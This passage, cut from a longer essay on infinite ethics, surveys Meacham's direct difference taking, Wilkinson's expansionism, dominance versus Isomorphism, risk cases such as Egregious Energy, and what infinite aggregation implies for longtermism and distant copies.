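- **Infinitely many contributions in a finite region.** Suppose someone has infinitely many satisfied desires about the room they are in, and a drug would halve the strength of each. The room's total is infinite with or without the drug, so the original problem returns inside the region. Meacham sees no repair that does not bring in a second rule.

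How much these last two problems matter depends on what has value. Wilkinson argues that a finite region can physically contain only a finite amount of pleasure, and that the same is true of most other plausible kinds of value. A hedonist can therefore largely set these problems aside, but someone who values satisfied desires can't, and Meacham wants a rule that works for both theories.

Relativity is a problem for expansionists even if an agent is certain that it is true, because the set of points within a fixed interval of a given point is infinite. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson considers the problem of comparing outcomes in such a universe about as severe as the original problem of infinite totals. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* sketches a solution, but it requires value to be proportional to the volume of spacetime it occupies. This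 requirement again suits pleasure better than satisfied desires, which have no obvious duration.

### Persons or positions

Expansionists can reply to Population Density that every rule for infinite worlds must give up something attractive. Dominance is the principle that an option is better if it is nowhere worse and somewhere better. Wilkinson uses a line of dancers to show that Dominance can't hold for both persons and positions in infinite worlds, though it can in finite ones.

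An infinite line of dancers can perform either of two dances. In both, every odd-numbered dancer has a utility of 1 and every even-numbered dancer has 0. In the first dance they stand in numerical order, so the values along the line are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. In the second, the odd-numbered dancers stand further apart, so the values are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Each dancer is equally well off in both dances, so dominance over persons implies that the dances are equally good. But every fourth position, starting with the third, is worse in the second dance and no position is better, so dominance over positions implies that the first dance is better.

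Many philosophers take persons to be the ultimate locations of value. Jonsson lists Vallentyne, John Broome, Bostrom and Askell among them, and notes that Arntzenius takes no stance. Carlsmith also leans towards persons and gives an example adapted from James Cain. In the "zone of suffering", infinitely many immortal people start out happy, and each day one more of them becomes sad forever. At any time only finitely many people are sad, but each person is happy for a finite time and then sad for eternity. The "zone of happiness" reverses happiness and sadness, and Carlsmith would rather live there.

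Neither rule requires an agent to choose the zone of happiness. If each day of a person's life is one contribution, there are infinitely many gains and losses, so Meacham's rule permits either zone. If the people are evenly spaced along a line, Arntzenius's rule also permits either. A region that grows quickly in time and slowly in space contains mostly days after people's moods have changed, which favors the zone of happiness. A region that grows quickly in space and slowly in time favors the zone of suffering.

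Wilkinson's main argument for positions is that choosing persons leaves too many options incomparable. In Firing Line, the people who die only under one plan and those who die only under the other are two infinite groups that could trade places. By the reasoning used for the two groups in Goodman and Lederman's framework, neither plan can be better, and they can't be equally good. Wilkinson thinks that real choices are often like this, because different acts can benefit different infinite sets of future people. Askell accepts the incomparability and keeps dominance over persons. Wilkinson rejects this because he thinks a theory of value should never leave the options incomparable in a choice that someone actually faces.

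Comparing positions does have an advantage when an act changes who will exist. In Jonsson's example, Meacham's rule permits both conservation and depletion if no one exists in both futures. Arntzenius's rule doesn't require matching people across the two futures. If each generation lives in the same place under either policy, conservation is ahead by *n* − 4 after *n* generations, so Arntzenius's rule makes it obligatory.

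But simple expansionism also does not rank the outcomes of many ordinary choices. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a writer can finish a paper that will save *k* lives or watch television instead. The choice also changes when people meet and which children they conceive, which produces endless random differences, each as likely to be good as bad. As the region grows, the difference in value between the two outcomes within it rises and falls at random. With probability 1 it returns to zero again and again, however large *k* is, so neither outcome stays better than the other.

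Wilkinson's repair multiplies each lead by the distance over which it holds as the region expands, then adds up the results, counting the other world's leads as negative. One world is better if this sum goes to infinity. The repair works when a queen chooses between two dates, half a year apart, for a yearly holiday that will go on forever. The later date makes the first holiday slightly better. But in each year added to the region, the earlier date is ahead by almost a whole holiday for half the year and behind by only the small improvement for the other half, so the sum goes to infinity in favor of the earlier date.

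Wilkinson also applies the repair to a family that moves an endless series of Christmas celebrations to a new address. He argues that the sum stays bounded, which would make the two worlds equally good, but the leads don't shrink fast enough for that. If the expansion starts at a distance *a* from the old home and *b* from the new one, the lead in year *n* lasts for a distance of about |a² − b²|/(2n). These distances add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which goes to infinity. The sum therefore favors whichever home is nearer to the starting point, and the repaired rule doesn't rank the two worlds.

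In the writer's case, Wilkinson argues that the probability of the sum staying within any fixed bounds goes to 0, so one outcome must be better. That doesn't follow, because a sum can leave every fixed bound and still keep changing sign. After *n* random differences with finite variance, the sum is typically about as large as n^1.5 and about equally likely to be positive or negative. Any fixed number of early differences, together with the *k* lives, contribute only in proportion to *n*. So no early advantage lasts, and with probability 1 the sum swings between ever larger positive and negative values. The repaired rule still doesn't rank the writer's two outcomes, and Wilkinson's complaint about dominance over persons applies to his own view too.

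### Isomorphism against dominance

Another objection to both Meacham and Arntzenius relies on a principle that Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero defend in *With infinite utility, more needn't be better* (2000), and that Meacham calls Isomorphism. According to this principle, two outcomes are interchangeable if their contributions can be matched one to one so that matched contributions have the same value. The idea is that only the pattern of values matters, not who has which value.

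Suppose there is one person for every integer, and each contribution is a whole life.

| Person | ... | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | ... | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... |
| Act 2 | ... | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | ... |
| Difference | ... | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |

Both acts produce exactly one life at every whole-number level, so Isomorphism makes them interchangeable. But everyone is better off by 1 under Act 1, so the differences sum to ∞ and Meacham's rule forbids Act 2. Arntzenius's rule also forbids it if the people are evenly spaced and stay in the same places.

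The two principles don't conflict in finite worlds, where making everyone better off always raises the total and so changes the pattern of values. In *Infinite Utilitarianism*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) discuss the conflict in infinite worlds and defend dominance against Hamkins and Montero. In *Infinite time*, Vallentyne (2001) concludes that theories that add up value in finite cases can't satisfy both dominance and full neutrality in infinite ones.

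Meacham concedes that the objection has some force, but he finds dominance more compelling than Isomorphism. Carlsmith's discussion shows why many people agree. If Isomorphism holds, it makes no difference whether an agent lowers everyone in the table by 1 or by a million, or whether someone adds infinitely many people at −1 to a world that already has infinitely many at that level. Meacham's rule forbids both lowering everyone and adding those people.

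We can give up Isomorphism and still keep some impartiality. Dominance is compatible with the weaker condition that Goodman and Lederman use, which requires people to swap places in the same way in both worlds. No matter how the people in the table swap places under this condition, everyone is still better off by 1 under Act 1.

Carlsmith still finds Isomorphism appealing when he imagines a third world with the same pattern of values but entirely different people. This world seems exactly as good as the outcomes of Act 1 and Act 2, but if dominance holds, it can't be equal to both. On Meacham's rule it is equal to neither, because it has no one in common with the other two worlds, so each person is compared with 0 and the gains and losses are infinite. An agent choosing between the third world and either of the others may choose either option.

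## Uncertainty and the far future

Direct difference taking calculates expected values one contribution at a time, which gave a sensible result in Candy Gamble. But Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation and risk* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 2023) describes a case where this method recommends an act that is certain to make the world infinitely worse.

### Egregious Energy

A society can adopt a new energy source. It would benefit people for a limited time, but its pollution would then harm everyone who comes later, forever, by smaller and smaller amounts. Nobody knows how long the source would take to start working, and the longer it takes, the more people it would benefit. The same people will exist either way. The table shows how much better or worse off each person would be, in order of birth.

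| Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | ... | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | ... | −∞ |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | ... | −∞ |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | ... | −∞ |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | ... | −∞ |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | −∞ |
| Expected value | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | ... | 2 |

Each group is twice as large as the one before, and the harm to each member is half as large, so every harmed group loses 1 in total. In each row the gains are finite and infinitely many groups lose 1, so the sum is −∞ in whatever order the values are added. But everyone's expected value is positive. Person 4, for example, has a 1/8 chance of gaining 2 and a 3/4 chance of losing 1/4, for an expected value of 1/16. The expected values add up to 1 + 2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + ... = 2. If direct difference taking applied here, it would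 make adopting the energy source obligatory.

Wilkinson thinks this is clearly wrong, because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Betterness: if every possible outcome of one option is better than every possible outcome of another, the first option is better. He grants that some people will have the opposite intuition, since refusing the energy source makes every person's prospects worse. He replies that a decision theory should help us get what we ultimately care about, which on an additive theory is a better world overall.

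Meacham also has an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about the case. In the first row, person 1's gain of 2 exactly offsets the losses of persons 2 to 7, so that outcome is just as good as one where persons 1 to 7 all get 0 and everyone else's losses stay the same. If we change the remaining rows in the same way, nobody has any chance of a gain, and the method switches to rejecting the energy source, even though we have only replaced each outcome with an equally good one. The method's ranking of gambles therefore depends on something other than how good and how likely the outcomes are.

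Wilkinson proposes adding up differences within each outcome before taking expectations. In the simplest version, one picks a baseline outcome, sums each outcome's differences from it, and weights the sums by probability. If the baseline is doing nothing, every outcome of the energy source sums to −∞, so using the source is worse than doing nothing.

This version can't handle Candy Gamble, where the sum is ∞ with probability 1/3 and −∞ with probability 2/3, so Wilkinson has a stronger version that compares the steps between outcomes. The step from every baby having 1 to every baby having 2 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Doing nothing guarantees the first step. The gamble has a 1/3 chance of achieving both, which is worth 2/3 of a step on average, so doing nothing is better. Meacham's rule gives the same result.

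The stronger version has gaps too. It requires the same locations in every outcome, so it doesn't apply if an act changes who exists. It also needs a way to compare the sizes of the steps. Suppose one option gives people 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for certain, and another gives everyone 2 with probability 0.49 and 0 otherwise. If outcomes can be ranked only by order-independent sums, Wilkinson's rule doesn't rank the two options. Direct difference taking doesn't rank them either, because the second option gives infinitely many people an expected loss of 0.02 and infinitely many an expected gain of 0.98.

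### What the limit on states achieves

Egregious Energy has infinitely many states, one for each possible starting time, but Meacham assumes only finitely many. He doesn't argue for this assumption, but one can show that it rules out every case of this kind.

Let act *a* have finitely many possible outcomes o_i with credences p_i, and act *b* finitely many outcomes o′_j with credences q_j. Suppose each outcome of *a* is worse than each outcome of *b*, in the sense that the differences have a negative sum on every acceptable numbering. Since the credences for each act add up to 1, the difference in expected value for contribution *n* is

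Σ_i p_i · u(o_i, n) − Σ_j q_j · u(o′_j, n) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j · [u(o_i, n) − u(o′_j, n)]

Adding this up over all contributions gives a weighted sum of finitely many series, each of which goes to a negative number or to −∞. The total is then negative or −∞ on every acceptable numbering, so direct difference taking forbids *a*. With infinitely many outcomes, the last step fails because changing the order of two infinite sums can change the result.

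In the energy case, the change is abrupt. Suppose the source must start working by the time of the *m*th row, so that row is assigned all the remaining probability. The first *m* groups then have a total expected gain of less than 3, and every later group has an expected loss of 1. So the rule forbids the energy source however large *m* is, and requires it only if there is no latest starting time.

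The restriction is still a drawback. Meacham introduced it to set aside bets like the Pasadena game, but in Egregious Energy each person's expected value is well defined, and nobody gains or loses more than 2. Meacham also argues, against Arntzenius, that a rule must work for any agent who gives some credence, however small, to island universes. By that standard, the rule should also work for an agent who can't name a latest date by which a technology will start working or humanity will die out. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our actual evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the future's value that standard expected value theory can't evaluate.

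### Better for each person or better in each state

Lifting the restriction requires choosing between two principles. According to *ex ante Pareto*, an option is at least as good overall if its prospects are at least as good for each person, and better overall if they are better for each person. Under *statewise dominance*, an option is better if it turns out better in every possible state. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) show that the two principles conflict for many theories besides utilitarianism.

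In one of Meacham's examples, infinitely many hotel guests are split into a red team and a blue team. Each team is divided into cohorts, and the *n*th cohort has 2 to the power n² members. In the game One Team Wins, a coin toss picks a team, and then a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, everyone in the winning team's *n*th cohort gets a cake. In Both Teams Can Win, if the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1, everyone in the *n*th cohort of both teams gets a cake.

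| First heads on toss | Cakes if One Team Wins | Cakes if Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

Both games give each member of the *n*th cohort the same chance of a cake, 1 in 2^(*n* + 1). Ex ante Pareto therefore implies that the games are equally good. But One Team Wins always hands out more cakes, so it is better by statewise dominance.

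Hong and Russell's general theorem adds only two weak assumptions. One is that large enough gains to some people can make up for any loss to finitely many others. The other is that a large enough benefit in some states can compensate a person for losing a benefit in other states that are no more likely. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, and many risk-averse people can accept both.

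Both the example and the proof require infinitely many states. If the tosses had to stop after *N* tosses, the *N*th cohorts would have no chance of a cake in Both Teams Can Win, and the games would no longer be equally good for everyone. All four principles are compatible for gambles with finitely many outcomes, because direct difference taking satisfies them all. The derivation above applies to statewise dominance if we compare outcomes one state at a time.

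Hong and Russell argue that a theory that violates statewise dominance is "just changing the subject", because what we care about is getting better outcomes. But giving up ex ante Pareto is also hard to accept, because exposing everyone to some risk of harm can then be worse than exposing everyone to a larger risk of the same harm.

### When the infinite remainder cancels

These problems matter for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mainly determine the value of present acts. The most direct argument for it adds up value over the enormous number of people who may live in the future. Tarsney and Wilkinson (in *Essays on longtermism*, 2025) ask whether this argument still works if that number is infinite.

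They rely on a principle that both Meacham and Wilkinson can accept. For each location and each level of value, we take the probability that the location has that value under the first act, subtract the probability under the second, and multiply the difference by the value. If the sum of these products is positive whatever order we add them in, the first act is better.

On this principle, an agent can ignore every location whose prospects are the same under both acts. Suppose two acts both give infinitely many people a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 0, and differ only for three other people. If the expected values for those three are 2, 1 and 0 under the first act and 1, 0 and 1 under the second, the totals are 3 and 2, so the first act is better by 1. Direct difference taking gives the same result.

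Tarsney and Wilkinson think that most ordinary choices are like this. The effects of our acts can't travel faster than light, and life as we know it will end when the universe runs down. Our acts may affect which Boltzmann brains form after that, but we have no evidence that any particular one is more likely to form if we do one thing rather than another.

The same reasoning helps with Wilkinson's writer, whose choice has endless random effects that expansionists can't rank. If each possible future person has the same prospects whatever the writer does, those effects cancel before direct difference taking adds anything up. That leaves only the lives the writer's paper will save, so finishing it is obligatory.

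### Infinite effects that an agent can predict

An act may sometimes predictably change the prospects of infinitely many people. According to some speculative hypotheses, our descendants could create new universes or run infinitely many computations in a finite time. If so, anything that makes humanity more likely to survive also makes infinitely many lives more likely. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that the difficult cases may therefore be the ones longtermists care about most.

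Some of these cases are easy to settle with Meacham's rule. Suppose an act raises the chance that an infinite population will exist, with everyone at welfare level 1, from 0.50 to 0.51. Each possible person gains 0.01 in expected value, so the differences sum to ∞ and the act is obligatory. It would still be obligatory if a billion people alive today would die as a result, or if it raised the chance by only one in a trillion. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that theories of this kind should give infinite improvements absolute priority over finite ones. This priority strengthens the case for longtermism, since almost all infinite improvements would lie in the far future.

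Direct difference taking also ranks some acts that Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle doesn't. Suppose an infinite population has a 10% chance of existing. An act raises the chance that everyone in it will have a value of 2 from 5% to 5.1%, and lowers the chance that everyone will have a value of 1 from 5% to 4.9%. Each person's expected value rises by 0.001. But if we count the two levels of value separately, there are infinitely many gains of 0.002 and infinitely many losses of 0.001, so the sum depends on the order in which we add them. Tarsney and Wilkinson fix this by measuring value from a baseline outcome. Direct difference taking doesn't need a baseline, because it combines the two changes for each person before adding across people.

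The rule gives no guidance when the population is mixed. Suppose infinitely many people would have a well-being of 1 and infinitely many others −1. Raising the chance of their existence from 0.50 to 0.51 gives infinitely many gains of 0.01 and infinitely many losses of 0.01, so the rule permits both raising the chance and leaving it at 0.50. It would still permit both if the happy people had 1,000 each.

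The same happens if an act affects the values or institutions of a future society. Suppose that people there will have either 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on or 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on, and an act shifts 0.01 of probability from the second pattern to the first. Half the people then lose 0.01 in expectation and the other half gain 0.02, and direct difference taking permits either choice. If the people are evenly spaced along a line in this order, an expansionist can say the shift is an improvement, because the first pattern has an average of 4 and the second has an average of 3.5.

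This permissiveness also applies to choices with large finite stakes. Suppose an act would save a million people now, but would also change the chance of a mixed infinite population by one in a trillion. The gains and losses are then both infinite, and the million lives don't affect the verdict, so the agent is permitted to let them die. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite effects will either leave the case for longtermism intact or undermine it by making many real choices incomparable, but they don't think we can yet say which.

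The case for working on risks from advanced AI is one application of the longtermist argument that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill set out in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. These results therefore apply to it too, and Meacham's rule neither gives it special support nor refutes it.

### Different people and distant copies

Acts that affect the far future usually change who will exist. If two acts lead to futures with no people in common, direct difference taking gives no guidance between them, as in Jonsson's example of conservation and depletion. It permits a policy that leads to infinitely many people at welfare level 1, even if another policy would lead to infinitely many different people at level 100.

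This verdict assumes that the agent knows which people would exist under each policy. Suppose instead that each of two possible populations has a 50% chance of existing under either policy, and the policies differ only in whether the people who exist will have lives worth 100 or 1. Each possible person then has an expected value of 50 under the better policy and 0.5 under the worse one, so the better policy is obligatory. Ignorance about who will exist can therefore make the rule more decisive, as long as the agent's evidence doesn't make different people more likely to exist under different policies.

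Copies of the agent raise a further problem. An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many people who are almost exactly like you and face almost exactly the same choice. On the causal reading of the rule, their choices don't depend on yours, but on the evidential reading, your choice is evidence about theirs. Meacham points out that an agent's acts aren't probabilistically independent of what happens in a duplicate of the agent's surroundings.

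Carlsmith discusses such a choice between donating money and taking a holiday. Suppose the money is worth 50 to a stranger and 1 to the donor. On the causal reading of direct difference taking, donating is better by 49 and therefore obligatory. On the evidential reading, donating makes it more likely that each copy donates too. Infinitely many strangers then have better prospects and infinitely many donors have worse ones, so you may do either.

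In an infinite universe, an evidential decision theorist who uses Meacham's rule would therefore lose most ordinary reasons to make sacrifices to help others. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that even a small credence in evidential decision theory might have this effect if we treat uncertainty about decision theories like uncertainty about facts.

### Possible responses

One response is to adopt a stronger ranking that uses people's positions in space and time. If the copies and the strangers they help are spread evenly through space, such a ranking favors donating. But it also favors crowding in Population Density, so that problem returns. And according to a theorem by William Zame, which Tarsney and Wilkinson cite, any ranking that favors making everyone better off and is neutral when finitely many people swap places either leaves some outcomes incomparable or has no explicit description.

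Discounting would make the totals finite by giving people less weight the further away they are in time. If space is infinite too, we would have to discount for distance. Hong and Russell object that the weights must shrink towards zero, which treats people very unequally. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a gain of 0.001 for the first person counts for more than a gain of 1 for everyone from the twelfth person on.

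One could also ignore very small probabilities, and therefore ignore the hypotheses about new universes and infinite computers. This wouldn't help with distant copies, because the theories that imply them aren't that improbable. It would also make ex ante Pareto conflict with statewise dominance, even with finitely many states. Suppose we treat a chance of one in a million as zero, and a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake. Nobody's prospects are then better than with no lottery, so ex ante Pareto implies that the lottery is no improvement, even though someone gets a cake in every state.

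The most radical response is to give up the idea that ethics is mainly about making the world as a whole better. In *Every History*, Knutzen argues that an infinite universe would contain every finite history that the laws of physics allow, and that nothing we do affects which of them occur. If you help someone called Ayumi, some of your duplicates elsewhere will refuse to help hers, and the laws of physics, not your choice, determine what proportion help. Your choice affects your local history but not the moral quality of the whole. Knutzen concludes that principles about promoting value should apply only to our own part of the universe.

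Meacham can resist this argument because it assumes that the value of the world depends only on the overall pattern of histories. That assumption is close to Isomorphism, which he rejects in favor of dominance. If you help Ayumi and nobody else is affected, one person is better off and no one is worse off, so direct difference taking makes helping obligatory. This reply works on the causal reading, but on the evidential reading the problem returns if helping makes anyone worse off, because there are infinitely many copies.

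Tarsney and Wilkinson would rather keep looking for a better way to add up value in infinite worlds. They think discounting, ignoring small probabilities and abandoning impartial value all have more serious drawbacks than the existing proposals for adding up value, but they acknowledge that nobody has found the right proposal yet.
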